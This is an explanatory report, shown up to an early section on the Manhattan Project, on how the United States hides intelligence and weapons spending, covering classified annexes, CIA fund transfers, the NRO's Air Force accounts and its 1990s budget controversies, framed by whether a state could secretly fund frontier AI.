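# Black budgets: how states hide technology spending, and whether they could hide frontier AI

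## What is a black budget, and how can a legislature vote money in secret?

A black budget is public spending whose purpose, amount or existence a government keeps secret. Governments use such budgets mainly for intelligence agencies and for weapons that lose much of their value once an adversary knows about them. The American case is the best documented. The US Congress must approve the money, and since the 1970s congressional inquiries, lawsuits and leaks have revealed much about how it does so without telling most members what they are voting for. How well this method works, and how much money it can hide, affects whether a state could secretly pay for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the computing needed to train and run them.

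The phrase is not an official term at the US Department of Defense. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), written for members of Congress, reported that most observers used it for any program without public funding figures, and also for programs whose odd names in the public budget books marked them as secret. The official terms are more exact, and an invented example makes them easier to follow.

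### One imaginary satellite

Suppose the United States wants a new listening satellite, Copper Finch, which will cost $600 million next year. If the satellite weren't secret, the President would ask for the money in the annual budget and Congress would pass an appropriation, a law that lets a government body commit a stated sum of public money for a stated purpose. The budget documents behind that law consist of line items, each with a name and a sum, such as "Copper Finch satellite, $600 million". The money would belong to a fiscal year, which in the United States runs from October 1 to September 30 and is numbered by the year in which it ends.

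If the satellite is secret, its entry moves to a classified annex, the secret part of a budget law or committee report, which only cleared readers may see. The explanatory statement for the 2026 defense appropriation, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, lists the classified annexes among the documents that define what counts as a separate budget item. Copper Finch's entry would therefore be as precise as any truck's.

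The Pentagon might also make Copper Finch a special access program, with stricter access rules than its classification level requires. A general's rank and top secret clearance would not be enough to get access. Some special access programs are openly acknowledged and some are not. In the 1980s, as Maroni explained, the Pentagon acknowledged the B-2 bomber program but did not acknowledge the F-117A stealth fighter until November 1988. Special access status controls who may know about a program, but it determines little about how the funding appears in the budget. Some special access programs had no funding entry of their own. If the secret was one capability added to an otherwise open weapon, the weapon's budget could pay for it.

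Finally, Copper Finch has to go in one of two intelligence budgets. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for the national agencies, including all of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for intelligence that supports military operations. As a rule of thumb, a satellite that serves several departments belongs mainly to the NIP, and one that meets a need specific to the armed forces belongs mainly to the MIP, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgeting. Some programs draw on both. Neither budget is a separate fund. Over 90 percent of NIP money in 2013 was inside the defense budget, according to the CRS report *Intelligence Spending and Appropriations*.

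### Four degrees of concealment

The mildest way to hide Copper Finch is to publish a budget total without a breakdown. Its $600 million is then included in an NIP figure of about $80 billion, and readers can tell only that the satellite costs no more than that.

A line openly marked "classified" can reveal more. It shows the sum, the military department requesting it and the type of account (operations, procurement or research), and hides only the purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding added up the lines for "classified programs" in the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 request and got $89.9 billion, or 10.6 percent of the request. Most of it was in the Department of the Air Force's budget, and part of that was pass-through funding, which other agencies control and spend. The primer warned that its total might miss classified money that isn't labeled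 as classified.

False or vague names hide that unmarked money. Copper Finch might be listed under "aircraft support equipment", so a reader would see neither the satellite nor its cost. Maroni declined to give the "keys" for finding programs "purposefully disguised in the defense budget", which is strong confirmation from inside Congress that disguised lines existed. Code names hide less. The Air Force once had a research line called BERNIE, and a reader could see that it existed and how much the Air Force wanted for it, but not what it was.

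Off-budget spending hides the most, because the state directs money that never becomes an appropriation, for example by ordering a bank to lend $600 million to the company that builds the satellite. A mislabeled appropriation still counts toward the government's total spending, so the total is correct even though the breakdown is wrong. Off-budget money is missing from the total too. The US Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, so the American practice has been to disguise appropriations rather than do without them.

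A single program can combine these methods. The CIA's money counts toward the published NIP total, but it reaches the agency through defense budget entries that don't include its name.

### How the money moves

The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) gives the fullest official description of how this disguise worked for the CIA's funding in the mid-1970s. It is the first volume of the final report of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, led by Senator Frank Church. Suppose the CIA is buying Copper Finch, and the money is hidden in an Air Force budget line for spare parts. The Air Force needs $4.4 billion for parts, but the public budget lists $5.0 billion.

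1. The Director of Central Intelligence, who then ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, recommends an intelligence budget to the President. The Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, examines it as closely as any other agency's. The head of that office then formally tells the chairmen of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees how much the CIA is to get and which entries in the President's public budget contain it.
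2. Small subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees go through the CIA's request in closed session and agree on a sum. Until 1974 even the names of the members of these special subcommittees were secret.
3. The agreed $600 million goes forward inside the spare-parts line. The full committees, and then the House and the Senate, vote on $5.0 billion for spare parts.
4. After the vote, the two chairmen notify the budget office of the size and true location of the hidden money.
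5. The budget office approves the amount and timing of a transfer, up to the limit the chairmen have set, and the Treasury moves $600 million from the Air Force to the CIA. The paperwork is the kind that any two agencies use when one pays the other.

The legislature passes an ordinary law and the Treasury fills in ordinary forms. The only secret is the true location of the money, which a few chairmen, subcommittee members and officials know.

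Every year the Treasury publishes a Combined Statement of what the government has received and spent. In the 1970s it had no entry for the CIA or for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The statement's grand total was accurate, but it listed money that other agencies had passed to the CIA as their own spending. In the example, the Air Force would seem to have spent $5.0 billion on spare parts. Each hidden dollar makes some other figure a dollar too high, and outsiders don't know which figures are inflated, so they have reason to doubt all of them. The Church Committee reached that conclusion about the entire federal budget.

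In October 1975, Edward Koch, then a congressman from New York, told the House that Richard Helms, while director of the CIA, had refused to tell him the size of the agency's budget and had explained that it was included in a larger item. Koch asked whether that item might be Social Security, the public pension system. "We have not used that one yet, but that is not a bad idea," Helms replied. Only Koch's recollection supports the wording, but the joke fits the actual procedure, since the CIA's budget could be hidden in any sufficiently large item.

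Since the late 1970s, Congress has had standing intelligence committees, which set out the sums in classified annexes. But Best and Bazan (2006), in *Intelligence Spending*, found that intelligence programs were still largely contained in the defense budget without being identified there. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service still listed the CIA among the activities that classified defense money supports.

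### The law behind it

The arrangement began as an improvisation. In January 1946 President Truman set up a Central Intelligence Group with staff on loan from the State, War and Navy Departments and no budget of its own. Its second director, Hoyt Vandenberg, arranged a working fund out of those departments' allotments. This raised a legal concern, because a body more than a year old probably needed money that Congress had voted specifically for it. The National Security Act of 1947 turned the group into the CIA but left the funding arrangements in place.

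The CIA Act of 1949 supplied the missing authority. Best and Bazan quote its two key provisions. The first lets the agency transfer money to other government agencies and receive it from them, in sums that the President's budget office approves. The second, which is more important, lets it spend what it receives "without regard to limitations of appropriations from which transferred". An appropriation for spare parts can normally buy only spare parts, but that restriction no longer applies once the $600 million reaches the CIA. The Act also lets the director spend on objects of a "confidential, extraordinary or emergency nature" and account for the money with only a signed certificate. In *Confidential Funds*, a 1953 CIA study, the agency's lawyers observed that a literal reading gave the director absolute power over such funds. They concluded from the history of official inquiries into secret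 spending that the agency would have to be constantly vigilant against abuse.

Since 1793 Congress had allowed presidents to use certificates of this kind to withhold the details of some diplomatic spending. But Congress appropriated that money openly to a named body and stated how much of it was for confidential purposes. The 1949 Act made it possible to hide the amount and the recipient too.

This raises a serious constitutional question. Article I, Section 9 allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, and requires that "a regular Statement and Account" of all public receipts and expenditures "shall be published from time to time". The Church Committee concluded that the secret procedure "apparently violates" this clause, since neither the public nor Congress as a whole could learn what the government spent on intelligence. Because of the padding, they also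 couldn't learn what it spent on anything else.

William Colby, who directed the CIA from 1973 to 1976, had argued the opposite before a House committee in 1975, citing the clause's history. George Mason's early version would have required an account every year. James Madison had this changed to "from time to time" to give the legislature some discretion. Patrick Henry objected that the new wording made concealment possible, but it prevailed. Colby also pointed to the provision that lets each house of Congress keep parts of its proceedings secret, as a sign that the framers accepted some concealment.

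The Committee answered that Madison's change concerned timing. Supporters of the change had argued that a rigid yearly deadline would produce incomplete accounts and that a flexible one would produce fuller disclosure. The Constitution explicitly makes an exception for secret proceedings, but its clause on public money contains no explicit exception. Another defense of secrecy was that an accurate grand total is a sufficient account. The Committee replied that Congress could then appropriate the entire federal budget to one agency and have the money secretly distributed afterwards.

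The Committee seems to have the stronger argument on the text and the debates. Its position is weaker on how much the clause requires. It conceded that this was unclear, and that nobody in the 1780s expected an account of every shilling. The clause certainly requires something, but perhaps only a few large figures, so it is hard to use against any particular secret.

No court has used it that way. William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, sued to make the government publish the CIA's spending and to have the secrecy provisions of the 1949 Act declared unconstitutional. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he lacked standing, the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to bring a case, because he shared his complaint with every other taxpayer. The Court therefore did not decide whether secret appropriations comply with the clause.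 Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that perhaps nobody had standing to raise the question, and took that as support for the view that the matter belongs to Congress and ultimately to the voters. Best and Bazan, who also reviewed later cases, found that the courts have left Congress to define what the clause means. The secrecy therefore lasts as long as Congress consents to it, and what disclosure there is has come mostly from Congress and the agencies themselves.

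### The published totals

The Director of Central Intelligence released the first official total for US intelligence spending, $26.6 billion for fiscal 1997, in response to a lawsuit by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit group, according to the federation's *Intelligence Budget Data*. A figure for 1998 followed, then none for nine years. In 2007, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence, who by then coordinated the intelligence agencies, to publish the total appropriated for the National Intelligence Program (NIP) within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. A 2010 law extended the requirement to the amount requested. No statute requires disclosure of the total for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP), but the Pentagon has published it voluntarily since 2010.

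The recent figures, in billions of dollars, are these:

| Fiscal year | NIP requested | NIP appropriated | MIP requested | MIP appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| 2026 | 81.9 | – | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| 2027 | 81.9 | – | 50.0 | – |

Most of these figures come from *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a running table that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) maintains. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the NIP request for 2027, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives the matching MIP request. The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence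 Program* (2026) carried the department's October 30 announcement of the appropriated MIP. The appropriated NIP total for 2026 was due the same day, but no announcement seems to have appeared by early December.

The two requests for 2027 total $131.9 billion. By comparison, the Senate's defense bill for that year, which also funds the intelligence agencies, provides nearly $1.1 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

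The totals in the MIP column reveal little about what the money is for. The request for 2027 is $19.1 billion, or 62 percent, above what Congress appropriated for 2026. The department said only that the sum fits the Secretary's strategic priorities. The increase could be for new equipment or more operations, or it could come from officials moving existing programs into the MIP from other parts of the defense budget. The boundary was already shifting in 1994, when James Woolsey, then Director of Central Intelligence, called the tactical programs that now belong to the MIP a "loose amalgamation of activities that may vary from year to year".

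Colby had feared that publishing a total would reveal too much. He gave the example of the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane whose development pushed up the CIA's budget in the 1950s. If the Soviet Union had seen the increase, he argued, and noticed that the agency's parking lots were no fuller, it could have inferred that the money was going into a machine rather than more staff. If it had also heard from industry that an aircraft maker and a maker of mapping cameras had new contracts, it would have known that the machine was a spy plane.

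In that story, the adversary gets all the specific information from the parking lots and the contractors. It learns from the budget figure only that it may be worth looking. The Church Committee doubted that the figure would reliably reveal even that much. Its preliminary look at past CIA budgets found that major new activities had not always produced a bump, and that some bumps were hard to explain even with access to the files. Today's totals reveal even less. Between 2015 and 2025 the appropriated NIP rose or fell by an average of $3.3 billion a year, enough to hide Copper Finch, at $600 million, or a program several times its size.

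The two totals together do not equal the American black budget. They include some unclassified programs, particularly on the military side, and leave out secret weapons that are not intelligence programs, such as the B-2 and the F-117A when they were secret. The government publishes no total for those weapons.

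## How was the National Reconnaissance Office's money hidden?

The US Congress has funded the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, since 1961, but the Defense Department did not acknowledge that the agency existed until September 1992. The CIA's money was hidden in another agency's budget line, and the Treasury transferred it to the CIA after Congress voted. Much of the NRO's money instead stayed in the Air Force's accounts, where it looked like Air Force money, and the Air Force recorded the spending in its own official books.

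### From CORONA to the NRO

Before the NRO existed, the CIA and the Defense Department both paid for secret satellites. In 1958 the CIA and the Air Force began working together on CORONA, which became the first successful photographic spy satellite and flew under the public name Discoverer. In the usual account, the CIA secretly bought the cameras, while the Defense Department paid for the rockets and upper stages as part of an openly announced research program. Rocket launches are hard to hide, so they needed a cover story and a budget consistent with it, but the camera contracts could be kept entirely secret.

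In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, which ended American flights over its territory and made satellites urgent. That September the National Security Council, in the President's name, ordered parts of the Air Force's satellite work combined into a single high-priority program, according to a National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) summary of its founding documents. The NRO was created a year later, and the Air Force and the CIA managed it jointly. An agreement of August 1965 put the Secretary of Defense in charge and made the NRO a separate agency of the Defense Department. The work stayed in three parts, with the Air Force running Program A, the CIA Program B and the Navy Program C.

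The costs stayed partly separate too. Air Force accounts covered the satellites, but each organization paid its own employees. In *Review of National Reconnaissance Program*, Schmidt and Anderson (1977) counted 521 CIA employees who worked directly for the NRO in fiscal 1977 and found their cost in the CIA's budget.

### One budget in two versions

In June 1976 the House Appropriations Committee told its investigative staff, headed by David Schmidt and C. R. Anderson, to establish the true cost of the NRO's programs and find out which other budgets paid for parts of them. The staff questioned officials, visited contractors and inspected records. Their 182-page report was the first independent and comprehensive review of the program. The NRO released it in June 2025, with most of the important sums deleted.

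The NRO began each year's request with a secret book that justified its budget to the congressional committees. Congress had received less until the mid-1970s, but in September 1975 the House committee demanded complete books from all the intelligence agencies. The NRO's book for fiscal 1978 had 344 pages, plus 294 pages of annexes. It was organized by satellite system, such as HEXAGON, which searched wide areas on film, and GAMBIT, which photographed chosen targets in finer detail. A cleared reader could see what the NRO wanted for each system in the coming year.

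Defense appropriations cover broad categories, such as missiles or research, rather than individual satellites. The NRO therefore divided its total among these categories and added each part to the Air Force's budget request.

An imaginary NRO satellite, Copper Finch, needs $600 million next year. The secret book has one entry for it. The NRO puts, say, $350 million into the Air Force's request for missile procurement, $100 million into "other procurement" and $150 million into research. The public sees three somewhat larger Air Force totals, "without attribution" to the NRO, as Schmidt and Anderson put it. Congress votes on those totals, and only readers of the secret book know that they include a satellite.

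In the early years, most of the NRO's money came from the Air Force's research account, with a smaller amount from procurement. As the satellites became routine, the procurement share grew. This created a risk that NRO money would dominate an account, making it poor cover because the Air Force would have too little to show for the money. From fiscal 1971, by informal agreement with the congressional committees, the NRO used three accounts: missile procurement, other procurement, and research, development, test and evaluation.

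The officials who designed the cover evidently thought that, even in an Air Force budget, an account could hold only so much secret money before it began to look suspicious, so they spread the money more widely. Outsiders can't check how close they came to that limit, because the released report is missing every figure from the table that divides the fiscal 1977 budget among the three accounts.

After the vote, the Air Force's budget office told the NRO's comptroller that the money had arrived, and the comptroller decided how to distribute it. Some went through ordinary channels to the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Organization, which could pass it on to other agencies. The rest went to a special accounting office at Air Force headquarters, which kept the details from staff without clearance. The Air Force's official records included all of the money. The NRO kept a second set of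 accounts by satellite system, so a payment listed there under HEXAGON might appear in the Air Force's records as missile procurement.

### Keeping the yearly sum even

The Defense Department normally asks Congress for the full price of a weapon at the start. It adopted this policy in the early 1960s, after Congress complained about programs that began with small requests and needed much more money later. The NRO instead used incremental funding, asking for one year's contract costs at a time. It did so from the beginning, when satellites were experimental, and continued after they became routine.

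If Copper Finch takes four years to build and costs $600 million a year, full funding puts the whole $2.4 billion in the first year's budget and nothing in the next three. Incremental funding puts $600 million in each year's budget. The total budget may not rise if an older satellite of similar cost is just being finished. Incremental funding therefore removes much of the telltale increase that William Colby feared.

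NRO officials told the committee that requesting money year by year keeps appropriations more even and "helps protect the covert nature of the program". Yearly requests also made it easier to adjust when a launch failure or technical problem upset the schedule, and they let the NRO start a new system with a small first payment.

Critics disliked that last advantage because Congress could end up committed to a satellite without ever having considered its full price. They also argued that yearly requests suited research but not the purchase of proven satellites. Schmidt and Anderson thought either method could work. They accepted that incremental funding hid spending better, but found that it weakened outside reviewers' control.

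The secret books made the second problem worse. They covered almost entirely the coming year, and the chapters on HEXAGON had many pages about the satellite but only a few lines about what the money would buy. The President's budget office apparently received more detail than Congress and still found it insufficient.

The investigators proposed adding a five-year outlook and a fuller breakdown of each system's costs. This would have given Congress much of the information that full funding provides. It would have done little harm to secrecy, since the outlook would have gone into the secret book and left the Air Force's public totals unchanged. At least in this case, the spending could have stayed hidden from the public even if Congress had known more about it.

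The NRO had no formal waiver from the full-funding rule. The Air Force's deputy general counsel was not troubled by this, because senior defense officials knew about the practice and Congress had "full visibility" of it. That argument depends on the information in the books. Congress knew that the NRO budgeted one year at a time, but it often couldn't see what the later years would cost.

### Running costs, carryover and free help

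The NRO also had to pay the contractors who operated the ground stations. The armed forces have an operations and maintenance account for such work, but the NRO had no share in it, so it charged the work to "other procurement". A reader of the public budget would have assumed that this money bought equipment, but a substantial part of it paid for services.

The CIA could ignore the stated purpose of money transferred to it, but this money was in Air Force accounts, where the usual limits applied. Schmidt and Anderson called the practice a technical violation. They did not think it very serious, since the committees decided on each satellite system separately and knew what they were paying for. They recommended that the NRO explain the practice and ask for a waiver to cover it until someone found a permanent solution.

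Carryover, which is money that Congress has appropriated but the agency has not yet committed, made the yearly figures even less clear. If Copper Finch needs $600 million next year and the NRO has $50 million left over, Congress has to appropriate only $550 million. An outsider who identified every hidden dollar in that year's Air Force budget would still underestimate the satellite program's cost by $50 million.

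The amount could change again during the year, because the NRO sometimes asked the committees for permission to use more carryover than they had counted on when they approved the budget. Its total program therefore had no fixed ceiling. The investigators found no attempt to conceal this, but they wanted Congress to approve one maximum figure for the whole program and to treat carryover as one way of paying for it.

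The NRO was also bad at predicting how much money it would have left unspent. Its fiscal 1977 budget book forecast that nothing would remain at the end of fiscal 1976, and it later had to revise the forecast. The investigators blamed optimism about how quickly work would proceed. When a program runs late, its bills also come late, so unspent money accumulates.

A separate reserve was harder to see because the budget books gave no specifics about it. It was for paying contractors if the government canceled their contracts, so that the NRO would not break the law against committing more money than Congress had provided. In November 1975 the NRO told the committee that the reserve had not changed for three years. Schmidt and Anderson recommended cutting it substantially, spending the savings on the next year's program and showing Congress all the unspent money in one place. Twenty years later,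 unspent money caused the worst financial scandal in the NRO's history.

Other costs never entered the NRO's budget. In fiscal 1977 the NRO expected other organizations to pay for an estimated $212.9 million of its support. Congress had appropriated the money to those organizations, so this was not off-budget spending. The support included the work of 2,555 people. Of these, 1,669 worked directly for the NRO, and the other 886 were its share of people who served several customers, such as weather forecasters.

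The largest identifiable item was $64.1 million for military weather satellites. The Air Force had first developed them to meet the spy satellites' needs, but by 1977 all the military departments used them. The NRO couldn't separate its own share, so it counted everything except $7.7 million of specialized support for the armed services. Including this item probably inflates the $212.9 million as a measure of what the spy satellites cost.

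In other places the NRO may have paid too much. It shared an Air Force network of tracking stations, and in fiscal 1976 it received 43.1 percent of the tracking hours while paying 66.3 percent of the normal operating budget. But its satellites needed more staff and data processing than others, and aircraft caught their film capsules in midair. By a broader calculation, the NRO received about 67 percent of the services and paid 57.5 percent of the costs. Both calculations are reasonable, so even investigators with full access can't determine a single true cost for a secret program that shares people and equipment with open ones.

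### Accurate books, weak outside control

Schmidt and Anderson judged the budget books "accurate, reasonable, and responsive". They found adequate accounting, no substantive errors, and no sign that the NRO had tried to mislead the committee. The NRO's handling of GAMBIT funds in fiscal 1977 supports this. It had asked for $132.3 million, and Congress had cut $5 million. By March 1977 the NRO expected to need only $115.8 million. It reported the $11.5 million saving to the committees and asked for approval before using the money elsewhere.

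The investigators, however, studied how the NRO put its estimates together and did not test whether particular estimates were right. Their verdict of "accurate" therefore means only that the books fairly represented the NRO's plans. A satellite may still not have been worth its price, or a contractor might have been able to build it for less.

Hardly anyone else was checking that either. The NRO's headquarters staff of about 73 did not normally challenge the estimates of its three program offices, which kept most of the details. Cleared auditors examined the contractors, and the Pentagon and the CIA audited parts of the program, but nobody carried out management audits, which assess whether an agency is doing its job efficiently. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had received only limited briefings and by May 1977 had never done a comprehensive audit. The NRO had nevertheless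 implied in its fiscal 1977 book that the GAO reviewed it continually, an impression it corrected in the next year's book.

An agency can keep honest books and still escape scrutiny, because the books don't show whether the money was spent sensibly, only where it went. Secrecy left very few people who could criticize the NRO's spending, and they relied on the NRO to tell them what to look at.

### The headquarters building

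By the late 1980s Congress wanted the NRO's scattered programs in one place, and it authorized $30 million in fiscal 1990 to begin the reorganization. The NRO bought 68 acres at Westfields, a business development in Chantilly, Virginia. Because the NRO did not officially exist, it needed someone else to sign for the land. *Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), a history published by the NRO's research center, describes how a subsidiary of the aerospace company Rockwell represented it publicly, so that Rockwell appeared to be building itself an office. The NRO reimbursed the construction costs and paid no fee on top of them.

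The cover for the NRO's headquarters project remained in place for almost two years after the government acknowledged the agency. In August 1994 President Clinton declassified the project, and the Senate intelligence committee held a public hearing on the four towers, which had about a million square feet of space. The senators had known that the NRO was building a headquarters, but they complained that, despite their clearances, nobody had shown them its size and total cost in a form they could review.

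In its secret budget, the NRO divided its requests into new initiatives, ongoing initiatives and a "base", which was supposed to cover existing capabilities. It put its headquarters building in the base, along with leases and other support costs. Jimmie Hill, the NRO's deputy director, explained that a building adds nothing to the country's ability to collect intelligence and so was not a new initiative. That definition would allow a headquarters of any size to go into the base.

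The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing record, *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), shows that its vice chairman, John Warner, pointed to two earlier requirements from Congress. A 1991 conference report had made the NRO's purchases of land and buildings subject to prior approval, and the report for fiscal 1994 had told intelligence programs to explain their entire requests, not only the changes from the year before. The fiscal 1995 request still included the building in its base budget. Another senator, Howard Metzenbaum, said that the NRO had never budgeted for the headquarters separately, even internally, and had trouble adding up the cost when the committee's auditors asked.

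Over the years Congress had in fact received several figures:

| Date | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | More than $195 million | Planned requests for fiscal 1991 to 1995 |
| May 1992 | $402.9 million | Full consolidation in fiscal 1993 to 1995, after adding several written answers together |
| November 1992 | $186 million | $175 per square foot, multiplied by the committee's staff |
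| Mid-1994 | $347 million | The total budget, as given to the committee's auditors |
| August 1994 | $310 million | The expected cost, including computers and furniture |

The first figure comes from a letter that the heads of the CIA and the Pentagon sent to the committee's chairman at the time, as The Virginian-Pilot reported. The others come from the hearing. The figures differ partly because they cover different things. But the NRO told the committee's staff in November 1992 that its price per square foot covered everything except taxes, utilities, furniture and office supplies. Those exceptions would have had to cost $124 million to bring the total to $310 million.

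The NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, conceded that the budget should have shown the building separately and in full, but denied that the NRO had intentionally hidden it. His predecessor, Martin Faga, had written to the committees about the project, and an investigation later found 22 of his letters, according to Moreno. The House intelligence committee took the NRO's side. Its chairman defended the agency on the House floor (Glickman, 1994, *No Intent Found to Deceive Congress on Virginia Facility for the Intelligence Community*), and another member, Larry Combest, blamed the senators for not paying attention to their own committee's work.

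The senators accepted part of the blame. Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, said it should have asked more questions. He and others also proposed capping the project's cost at $310 million, as the Congressional Record's *DeConcini (and Others) Amendment No. 2557* (1994) shows, and withholding $50 million of the NRO's money until the executive branch had finished a review.

A joint Pentagon and CIA team completed the review in November 1994. It found no intent to mislead Congress and considered the construction cost of $153 per square foot reasonable. It also found that the NRO had broken the intelligence agencies' budget guidelines, which required it to present the building as a new initiative. Nobody independent had checked how much space the NRO needed, and the building had room for another 500 to 1,000 people.

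The team worked for the two organizations that jointly ran the NRO, so its view of the NRO's motives deserves some caution, though the House committee's agreement makes it more credible. The NRO had sent so many letters that the charge of deliberate deception is hard to sustain. But the senators were right that the NRO had not given them a clear total. To work it out, a reader had to find several answers from different years and add them up correctly.

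A broad category and a series of partial answers were enough to keep the senators from seeing the cost, without any need for a false name. James Woolsey, the Director of Central Intelligence, was responsible for the budgets of all the intelligence agencies, but he testified that he too had learned the cost only very recently.

### The unspent billions

The questions about the building led to the discovery that the NRO had accumulated a great deal of unspent money. One Senate aide called it a "pot of gold", according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Both houses of Congress complained in June 1995, and John Deutch, by then Director of Central Intelligence, opened an inquiry. He then ordered a complete review of the NRO's spending and a reorganization of its financial management.

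*National Reconnaissance Office*, an online encyclopedia article, cites a September 1995 *Washington Post* report that the NRO had kept between $1 billion and $1.7 billion without informing the CIA, the Pentagon or Congress. The article puts the eventual total at $3.8 billion. These figures are secondhand, and the exact amount is less certain than the fact that the NRO kept undisclosed money. If $3.8 billion is right, it was about 14 percent of the estimated annual budget of all American intelligence agencies, which The Spokesman-Review gave as $28 billion.

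The NRO's history calls this the "forward funding" issue. The term means money that an agency receives before it needs it, which suggests the balance was a matter of timing. The 1977 report gives that explanation some support. Satellite programs ran late, the NRO underestimated its leftover funds, and the Air Force accounts allowed it to keep money for several years, so a large balance could build up without theft or disguise.

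Timing doesn't explain why the NRO's superiors were surprised. Congress had been using the NRO's carryover to pay for later budgets since at least the 1970s, and this system depended on the NRO reporting how much it had. Schmidt and Anderson had warned that these estimates were poor and had asked for a full statement of unspent balances each year. An agency that slightly overstates its needs every year can accumulate billions, especially if outsiders can't compare its budget with its bills.

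Deutch and William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, dismissed Harris and Hill in February 1996, saying that the NRO had to improve its management practices and restore its credibility. Moreno credits the two affairs with better accounting and closer attention to Congress. For decades, the satellites' success had been enough to satisfy most of the people who knew about them.

### What the NRO still withholds

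The documents now available explain the method much better than the amounts. In June 2025 the NRO released the 1977 investigation and the statement its director had used to present the budget to a Senate subcommittee (Plummer, 1976, *Fiscal Year 1977 National Reconnaissance Program*). The released version of the investigation still omits the NRO's annual totals, the amounts in the three Air Force accounts, the carryover and the size of the termination reserve.

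The deletions are inconsistent. The $64.1 million for weather satellites is missing from the chapter that discusses it but appears in the summary. The total cost of the 2,555 supporting staff is also missing, but the same sentence gives their average cost as about $16,270, which makes the total about $41.6 million. These items are minor, but they show how hard it is to remove one number from a budget when the numbers depend on each other.

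The Black Vault, a website that collects released government documents, requested the NRO's more recent budget books, for 2015–2016 and 2018. The NRO refused to release any part of them, and the site lost both appeals. The public can therefore study the 1970s arrangement in detail but cannot confirm how much of it survives. The Air Force's budget still contains pass-through funding, so one agency's money is still placed in another's accounts.

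## Which other large technology programs were hidden, and how did they come to light?

The NRO hid a fairly steady stream of spending for three decades. By contrast, a single crash program's costs climb steeply, but the program needs to stay hidden for only a few years. Five cases are well enough known to compare: the Manhattan Project, the U-2 spy plane, the American stealth aircraft (the F-117A and the B-2), Britain's first atomic bomb, and Chevaline, an upgrade to Britain's submarine missiles. The records are richest for the Manhattan Project and thinnest for the stealth aircraft.

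### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb began as a small item in the budget of the Bureau of Standards, then the government's tiny physics laboratory, where the Uranium Committee studied whether a bomb was feasible. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, points out that Congress was therefore funding the work before any member knew about it.

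That arrangement could not pay for factories. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed much of America's wartime science, told President Roosevelt that building a bomb would cost $400 million, of which $315 million would be new money. Bush wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and suggested that Congress give the President a sum to spend at his discretion. According to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), Bush's other letters show that he also feared no such committee would believe an atomic bomb was more than science fiction.

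General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later explained that the War Department at first funded it with money Congress had already voted. By 1944 the department needed new funds, so it put the requests into two existing accounts, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". The second name suggested faster deliveries of ordinary munitions. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter, traced $800 million of the money to a 1944 appropriation. She said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she went through the floor debates in both houses and found nobody questioning the item.

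Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall had arranged this silence in February 1944, when they met the three leaders of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Rayburn was to learn in advance where the bill would hide the money and tell the other two. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Stimson and Bush briefed four senators separately. Pry therefore counts seven informed legislators out of the 531 then in Congress, while Edmondson counts seven or eight.

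How much the seven understood is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* describes congressional leaders as writing a blank check while "completely in the dark". But Groves recalled Bush explaining the science and the weapon's potential, and Senator Elmer Thomas wrote in his memoir that he was astonished to hear about fission. The leaders seem to have known what they were funding, though almost everyone else in Congress did not.

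On February 25, 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and cost (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson, 1945). He supervised one of the project's two accounts, which had run short, and had just asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move other War Department money into it. When asked how much the project had cost so far, he said $1.2 billion, but he declined to answer several other questions. By contrast, Senator Millard Tydings later told a story in which Marshall asked a committee for a billion dollars without explanation, and the committee asked whether a billion would be enough.

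The most persistent critic was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid for his own trips to military sites to look for waste. The Army refused to let him into Oak Ridge, the project's huge site in Tennessee, or to explain why, which made him more suspicious. By February 1945 he was threatening to demand an investigation. Two friendlier colleagues suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial facilities, and Patterson recommended doing so. This would have accounted for a great deal of money without revealing what the factories made. Engel and a few other members visited Oak Ridge after Roosevelt's death. Harry Truman, as a senator investigating war contracts, had earlier dropped a similar inquiry when Stimson asked him to.

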